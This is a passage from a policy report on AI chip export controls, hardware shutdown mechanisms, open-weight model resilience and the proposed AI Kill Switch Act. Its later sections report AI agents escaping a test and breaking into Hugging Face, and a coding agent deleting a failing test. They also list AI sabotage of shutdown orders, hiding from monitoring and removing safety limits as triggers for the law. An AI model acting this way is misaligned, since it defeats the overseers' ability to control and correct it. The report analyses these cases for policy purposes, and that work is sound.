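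Few chips reached China under these licences at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, as telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received some of the chips.

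By then Beijing was also licensing imports of the chips case by case. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 600,000 were in storage there in November and that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

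The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, which would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each. That is consistent with several companies having 10,000 each, but 600,000 would have cost at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the reported number is too high.

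On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. The US government had not withdrawn its permission. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. In nineteen months the American government, the Chinese government and Nvidia had each interrupted the supply. A Chinese operator planning to expand had to allow for all three, but its installed chips kept running throughout.

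Chinese companies are easier to cut off when they rent chips abroad, because the provider can end the service. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to rent to Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

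Export licences also depend on knowing who the buyer is. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that the US government had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found its registered building near Beijing empty, and two analysts thought the company might be a front. Once a chip has left the United States, the Commerce Department must rely largely on paperwork and inspections to trace it.

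### How a chip could be made to stop

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table covers those most directly relevant to cutting off a chip after its sale.

| Mechanism | Who would hold the key | Ansari's rating | Does a product have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence that expires | A regulator, or several governments jointly | Needs research and development | No AI accelerator is known to |
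| A location check | Each chip holds its own, and the checker runs the servers | Near-term, if done in software | Yes, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| A limit on links between chips | Whoever approves each group of chips | Speculative | Only as a fixed lower speed |

**A licence that expires.** The most detailed design Ansari describes, by the researcher James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew it, the circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority uses a secret key to sign a new licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature with a public key permanently stored in the chip. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old licence.

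If no licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the circuit shuts off its piece of logic and the whole chip fails. Ten thousand such circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Another proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Such a lock would let the authority halt a deployment rather than only freeze it. If each licence lasted a month, refusing to renew it would stop the chip within a month. The authority could target one owner by refusing to renew the licences for that owner's chips. An air-gapped network would offer no protection, because its chips would still need new licences, even if staff brought those licences in on a disk.

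A lock could fail by letting unauthorised users run the chip. A company might find a flaw in the software that checks licences. Better-equipped attackers could disturb the chip's voltage during the check, or measure its power use to work out its secrets. A state's laboratory could rewire a single chip under a microscope, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips is implausible. He worries more about tampering during design or manufacture, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Anyone who stole the licensing authority's key could also approve any number of chips.

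A remote lock could also stop legitimate users, because the chip shuts down whenever no licence arrives, whatever the reason. A cyberattack on the licensing office might shut down chips used by hospitals as well as those held by smugglers. Requiring a majority of several governments to approve licences would make it harder for one government to abuse the power, but a disagreement among them could then stop everyone's chips.

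Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chips already in China would not have them. The most similar commercial product he mentions is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra features of a processor they already own.

A **location check** measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and sends back. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 25 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

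To fake a chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract its key and answer from a machine close to the server. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. The chip keeps working, and the server gets no answer, which could also mean that the chip is broken or in storage. A location check can stop a chip only if it is combined with a lock that shuts the chip down unless it proves where it is.

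Nvidia already sells a version of the check, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the software to monitor their chips, and it estimates the chips' location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reports that a certificate built into each chip signs the readings before they go to Nvidia. Nvidia introduced the software as a voluntary tool in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

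Training a large model requires moving data between thousands of chips at high speed. One proposal would let each chip communicate quickly only with a fixed group of approved chips, and keep its links to all others below one gigabyte a second. This would stop a buyer who owns many chips from combining them into one large training cluster.

This would have little effect on a deployment already in use. Inference often needs only one group of chips, and the limit would make no difference if that group were large enough to hold the model. New training methods also need less communication between chips. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia made for China under the 2022 export rules, even though they had slower links than the H100.

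### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

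Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoor for remote control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should never have one. He wrote that a hidden control would be a permanent weakness, because hackers and hostile states would look for it and the owner could not remove it. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, which eventually abandoned it after researchers found flaws. Reber accepted features such as lost-phone tracking, because the owner chooses to turn them on.

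Proponents of chip controls reply that a location check is not a backdoor, because the chip reports its location and accepts no outside commands. The design need not be secret either, and Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security circuits that a buyer's own engineers could inspect. Ansari adds that, as with nuclear inspections, the protection need not be perfect. It would be enough if tampering were not worth the expense or left traces that an inspector could find.

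This reply works well for location checks, and Nvidia's own product supports it, but it works less well for locks. Open-source circuits would let China confirm how a lock works, but an American licensing office could still refuse to renew the licences. Ansari regards this political objection as the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of the engineering. Reber's warning about a single point of failure also applies to a publicly known lock, since an attacker could target the licensing office.

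The H20 affair shows that the mere suspicion of a remote shutdown feature can affect chip sales. Chinese officials were already trying to reduce dependence on Nvidia, and talk in Washington of remote shutdown gave them a security argument for doing so. A law requiring actual locks in American chips would strengthen that argument in China and elsewhere.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to becoming law, would require a way to locate chips but not a way to disable them. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). That version gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism must show reliably whether someone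 has illegally diverted the chip.

The bill lets the department choose between requiring electronic location checks and requiring only periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a smuggler might move chips or bring them back before the inspectors arrive. Her objection is sound, though the department could write stricter rules than the bill requires.

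In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company announced its wider Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, found electronic checks to be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

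Support for the bill grew in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips. The White House had taken part in the drafting but had not endorsed them.

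Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include three bills in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

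Even if the Chip Security Act passes, the US government could not use it to disable a chip found in the wrong country. Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Depending on how often the chip had to repeat the check, this could amount to the expiring licence that Ansari says still needs research and development.

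### Huawei's Ascend chips and DeepSeek V4

A Chinese operator that can't get Nvidia chips can buy Ascend accelerators from Huawei. It has to install complete Ascend servers, because an Ascend chip uses different connectors and software and can't replace a broken chip in an Nvidia server. It also has to adapt its models to Huawei's software, which most developers know less well than Nvidia's.

DeepSeek adapted its open-weight model V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026. Any company that uses V4 can therefore add Huawei hardware without changing models. Being refused a licence for Nvidia chips would still cost the company money and delay it, but would not limit it to the chips it already has.

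V4 is better evidence that Ascend chips can run a leading model than that they can train one. American officials have accused DeepSeek of training models on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models suggesting they were trained on Blackwell. Ascend chips are enough for a deployment that only has to keep running an existing model.

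Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that the system delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system and used almost four times the electricity. This is a reasonable trade-off in a country with plenty of electricity, as long as Huawei can make enough chips.

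So far Huawei has not made enough AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could produce at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported a plan to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly as many as the H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong. When DeepSeek released V4, it said a shortage of computing power limited its service for the larger version, and that it expected to cut the price once new Ascend systems arrived in volume. Beijing has held back the H200s to keep a market for Huawei, even though this means a shortage now.

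Experts disagree about how quickly the gap will close. Ansari quotes one assessment that China is "generations behind" in key parts of chipmaking and another that its newest chips approach recent Western designs. Both can be true, since a country may design a good chip but struggle to manufacture it in large numbers. He also cites a game-theoretic study in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's development.

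China still depends on imports for two important parts of the process. One is the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for it. The US government restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled some and has since announced its own memory, but making it in volume is difficult.

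The other is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML. It uses older machines, which need more steps per chip and produce more defective chips. Eastland reports that ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The third bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would tighten that supply. Its current text would require ASML and its competitors to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing. If Washington refused permission, the machines would keep printing circuits, but Chinese engineers would have to repair them without the manufacturers' help, and Huawei's output would fall with each machine they could not fix.

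## Open-weight models and countries under sanctions

A company that runs DeepSeek V4 on its own Huawei servers could keep using the model if DeepSeek went out of business, and the same is true of every open-weight model. Such models therefore appeal to governments that fear being cut off by Washington, and to countries that American suppliers already refuse to serve. The operator still has to find chips, electricity and staff, and it depends on the developer for the next version.

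### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. They total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on a single 2-terabyte disk. Downloading them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. After that, the software that runs the model reads the weights from the operator's own disk and doesn't need to contact Moonshot. If Moonshot deleted the files from Hugging Face, existing copies would keep working and their owners could make more.

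A government can outlaw the use of an open-weight model, and most large companies would obey. But it can't collect the copies, because it doesn't know who has them. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that the best time to intervene is before the weights are published. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because its customers never had the weights.

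The download also includes code, and the standard command for starting Kimi K3 allows it to run. Malicious code could try to contact an outside server. An operator can guard against this by inspecting the code and running the model on a network with no internet access.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size the parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, but the published files are larger because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. The model does not fit in the memory of a common type of AI server, which has eight Nvidia H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. Two such servers have 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

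The model's design reduces the computation it needs, but not the memory. Its weights include 896 groups, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, or fragment of a word. The next token may need a different 16, so all of them have to be in memory.

One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that Kimi K3, running on two H200 servers, took 13 minutes to start and then produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total, or fewer than three per request, which is slower than most people read. The total was still rising at that point, so a better-tuned system could probably serve more people.

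Newer chips are much faster. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second for one request on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 370 when a small helper model drafts several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check.

Hyperstack, which rents out accelerators, ran the model on 32 older H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen chips would have had too little memory, and although 24 would have had enough, the model's layers do not divide evenly among them.

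| Hardware | Accelerators | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 8 | vLLM |
| Nvidia B200 | At least 16 | vLLM |
| Nvidia H200 | 16 | User report on Moonshot AI's page |
| Nvidia H100, 80 gigabytes | 32 | Hyperstack |
| Moonshot's recommended setup | 64 or more | Woodward and Rogoyski |

Hyperstack charged a "spot" price of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, for machines that it could take back at short notice. An operator that rents this way escapes the developer's control but gives the provider the power to halt the system.

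A large hospital group or a small ministry can afford the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rates, 16 accelerators would cost $480,000 to $800,000 and draw 21 to 29 kilowatts. A diesel generator could supply that power with about six litres of fuel an hour, so it would be easy to store enough for a long blackout. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million.

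Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. The H200 user gave up on vLLM because it loaded too much of the model onto each chip, and then had to make two changes to the official instructions. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes at least five people.

### Obtaining a model and running it

An operator needs some suppliers only to obtain a model, and others for as long as the model runs. The table applies to an organisation that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers.

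| What it needs | Purpose | Who could withhold it | Effect on a running copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Obtaining the model | The site or its government | None |
| Licence | Using the model lawfully | Moonshot, for some businesses | No technical effect |
| Next version | Keeping up with rivals | The developer or its government | Freeze |
| Accelerators and spares | Running the model | Chipmakers and exporting governments | Freeze |
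| Electricity and cooling | Running the model | The utility | Halt once backup power runs out |

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, copy and modify Kimi K3 indefinitely and free of charge. But a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Purely internal use is exempt, whatever the organisation's size.

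Moonshot can therefore decide which large cloud companies may sell Kimi K3, but not whether a ministry may use its own copy internally. Its control over cloud sales matters because few organisations will run a model this large themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter in which the Little Tech Association, a group representing American start-ups, predicts that most users will reach such models through specialised cloud providers. Those users depend on a hosted service, even though the weights are public.

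### How much weaker the fallback is

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate predates Kimi K3 and the closed models it now competes with, and the gap on particular tasks can be much larger than the average.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of leading American models and GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart.

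The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

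| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage, of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The zero out of 41 is hard to explain by luck, at least for this kind of software. The one complete network attack is weaker evidence, because with only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attack.

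UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the American models refuse some of this work, so a security team with an ordinary account would lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the table suggests. The institutes also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. AISI planned broader tests once the weights were public.

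The loss would be smaller for most work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are most urgent do not require the most capable models. Kimi K3 would be a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in developing exploits, but an organisation that used Fable 5 to summarise documents might hardly notice the switch.

### Russia and Iran

Open-weight models can help a country whose suppliers have already left, as they have in Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, and the United States and its allies have banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022. Russian companies have responded partly by training their own models, such as Sberbank's GigaChat, and partly by adapting Chinese ones. T-Bank, a large online bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. It needed no special permission from Alibaba, and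 neither company had to move goods across a border.

Chips have been a bigger problem for Russia than models. German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware to replace. In January 2025 Reuters reported that President Putin had told his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

Some chips still reach countries under sanctions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August that year. Each server of that type holds eight accelerators, so if all the servers arrived with H100s, they would contain about 8,900 of them, enough to run 277 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each. Trade records cannot show who uses the servers or for what.

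Nearly 300 copies of a strong model would be very useful in government offices or intelligence work. But 8,900 chips are less than a tenth of the 100,000-chip cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski use as the basic unit of frontier AI. Chips also wear out, and at the failure rates in Meta's logs, Russia would have to import roughly 280 to 800 replacements a year to keep all 8,900 working. Sanctions seem to have limited how much AI Russia can run and its ability to train leading models far more than its access to existing ones.

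Reliable public information about Iran is much scarcer. Iran can download the same weights as Russia, but there is no dependable count of its accelerators or good evidence of which models its government uses.

### A strategy for countries without leading developers

Woodward and Rogoyski, writing mainly for American allies such as Britain, advise these countries against trying to train frontier models. They recommend that a country instead negotiate guarantees of access, run models on servers it controls, keep an open-weight model as a fallback, share computing with its neighbours, train specialists and fix ordinary security weaknesses. They also advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to regularly practise switching to the open-weight fallback.

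Most of this is cheap by government standards. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that testing models and training people costs tens of millions a year. Domestic servers cost the most, at tens to low hundreds of millions.

That budget is enough for a useful service. At their cluster prices, $100 million would buy 2,000 to 3,300 accelerators. If each group of 16 performed like the two H200 servers, together they could handle about 6,800 to 11,000 requests at once. That would support 160,000 to 270,000 civil servants if each kept the model busy for 20 minutes of an eight-hour day and demand were spread evenly, but fewer if demand peaked at certain times. Agents need much more capacity because they can work without a break, so the same servers could run only 6,800 to 11,000 of them.

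A government also has to pay for fallback servers before it needs them. If it waited for a cut-off to order them, it would compete for scarce chips with every other customer that had lost access. It could use the servers every day for sensitive work and drop less urgent jobs during a cut-off, but it would then have less capacity than American companies had been providing.

Domestic servers also leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS finding that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Still, losing a chip supplier would prevent upgrades without shutting a system down, so a country that moves its most important work onto its own servers is considerably safer.

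The strategy is least useful to countries already under sanctions. Russia cannot negotiate a guarantee of access with Washington, and it has to buy AI chips through intermediaries at whatever price they ask. It can still use open-weight models and train specialists.

### Insurance that depends on Beijing

Maldonado calls the June shutdown "a gift to Chinese open-weight developers" because no American authority can recall their models. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that open weights protect users against the US government, but warn that the Chinese government could withhold future models. It might do so, for example, if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

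The US government could also weaken this protection. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association urged it to keep them available to American builders. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns with officials about Chinese models the same week, according to Axios reporting that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. American restrictions might close a download site or stop American cloud companies from offering a model, but they would not affect a copy already on a server in Paris.

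China's position on overseas access to its AI models was unclear for much of 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the developer Z.ai. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control.

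On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a licence would be necessary for the core technology, including the weights, of models that meet any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations
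- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks among the world's leaders

Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes the last condition as ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. (A Bloomberg report seems to apply these conditions only to models trained on sensitive Chinese data, but the law firm treats that data as a separate ground for control.) Kimi K3's successors and Alibaba's planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters would very probably need a licence.

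The proposal has large exceptions for open models. It would not cover technology that is already public, so copies of Kimi K3 would be unaffected. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, which carries the Bloomberg report, adds that the government would simplify procedures for open-source exports, for instance by licensing them automatically. A developer might then be able to publish its next model much as before. But the government could later stop granting licences automatically, and it would already have the legal means to refuse them.

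Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites without an export licence. The proposal is therefore stricter about weights, which China could never recall, than about hosted services, which a Chinese company could switch off. If developers responded by offering their best models only as services, foreign users would depend on China much as Anthropic's customers depend on the United States.

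The rules were still only a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, one part took effect immediately, requiring Chinese companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use model weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned in November that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

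Open weights therefore protect a government well against a sudden halt but poorly against a freeze on new releases. A government that has a copy of Kimi K3 and the servers to run it can ignore an order from either capital for months, and probably for years if its work does not require the latest abilities. If Beijing then stopped new releases, the model would fall further behind, and the government would have to improve it or turn to American or European open-weight models.

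China would also find it hard to cut off only one country in this way. Once a developer publishes weights, people in Paris, Moscow and Washington can all download them. To keep a new model from one country, China would have to stop its publication altogether, and its developers would then lose foreign users everywhere. China could still approve private transfers of unpublished weights to chosen buyers. Russia has fewer alternatives than France, so it would probably have to accept stricter terms for these transfers.

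## Laws that would require or regulate a shutdown power

Shutdown laws mostly concern hosted models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. The US government had no law written for shutting down AI models in June 2026, when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5. A bill in the House of Representatives would create a dedicated shutdown power, and the European Union has had such a power since August.

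### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The incident may have helped the bill get attention, but it did not prompt the drafting, despite concerns relayed in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Lieu's copy of the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

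The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

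Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. At the spot price of $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for an Nvidia H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 104 days on 20,000 chips.

The revenue condition could exclude new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 when officials wanted it offline. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. This would also give the department considerable control over what the law covers.

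### What companies would have to be able to do

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, would write rules requiring each covered company to maintain four abilities:

- to stop inference
- to end users' access
- to suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- to shut the system down

The bill does not define how a shutdown differs from stopping inference. Presumably it goes further, for instance by ending training too.

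According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no shutdown button and no direct access to a developer's servers. Officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so how quickly the system stopped would depend on the company's tools.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. In June, AWS customers who lost Fable 5 could similarly fall back on Opus 4.8. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents this graduated response as one of the three main things the bill would do, but the bill's text only requires CISA to consider it.

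The requirement to be able to stop inference would cause problems on classified networks, where Anthropic cannot reach the installed copies of Claude. The bill makes no exception for these copies, so read literally, it could require Anthropic to build the kind of remote switch that Pentagon officials had accused it of having. CISA could avoid this by letting the network's operator control the switch.

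The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. But it does not require companies to monitor their systems, so a company that monitored less closely would find fewer incidents to report. OpenAI took more than eight days to notice its agents' July attack, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have made the company notice sooner.

### When the government could order a shutdown

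The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds, provided they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws):

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
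- unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown tools
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill sets a high threshold for deaths and damage but none for loss of control. Its examples of loss of control are serious, such as a system that removes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights. But a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is also pursuing a goal nobody intended, so the department would have grounds to intervene in many minor cases. The Secretary could not lawfully shut down a whole model over such a case, because an order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

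The proportionality rule also considers only the incident and not the harm a shutdown might do to customers. CISA must take the risk to critical infrastructure into account when it writes its rules, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to do so when issuing an order. The company must notify users of the order as far as practicable. (Texas utilities, by comparison, must consult a large customer before disconnecting it, where feasible.)

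An order would have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill gives this right only to the company, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need another legal basis.

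A company that broke the law could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The emergency penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with annual revenue of $500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, which the company might be willing to pay for a short time. The department could then ask the Attorney General to go to court.

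### How the bill would have applied in 2026

The bill's text does not fit either the Fable 5 order or the Hugging Face intrusion well, although Lieu's office claims that it addresses the problems behind both.

A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 does not appear to be a covered incident by itself, because the person using it chooses the harmful goal and the model neither hides from its developer nor resists shutdown. A government lawyer could argue that Anthropic never intended Fable 5 to write attack code, which might make the jailbreak a loss of control. But the government's public case relied on a demonstration by Amazon's researchers, and a company could argue that the demonstration was structured testing. The bill leaves export controls as they are, so Commerce could have sent Anthropic the same letter in June even if H.R. 9917 had been law.

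The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both facts as reasons to doubt that the bill would cover the intrusion. The best argument that it would is that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and agents on another company's servers had plainly left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the whole run was a test.

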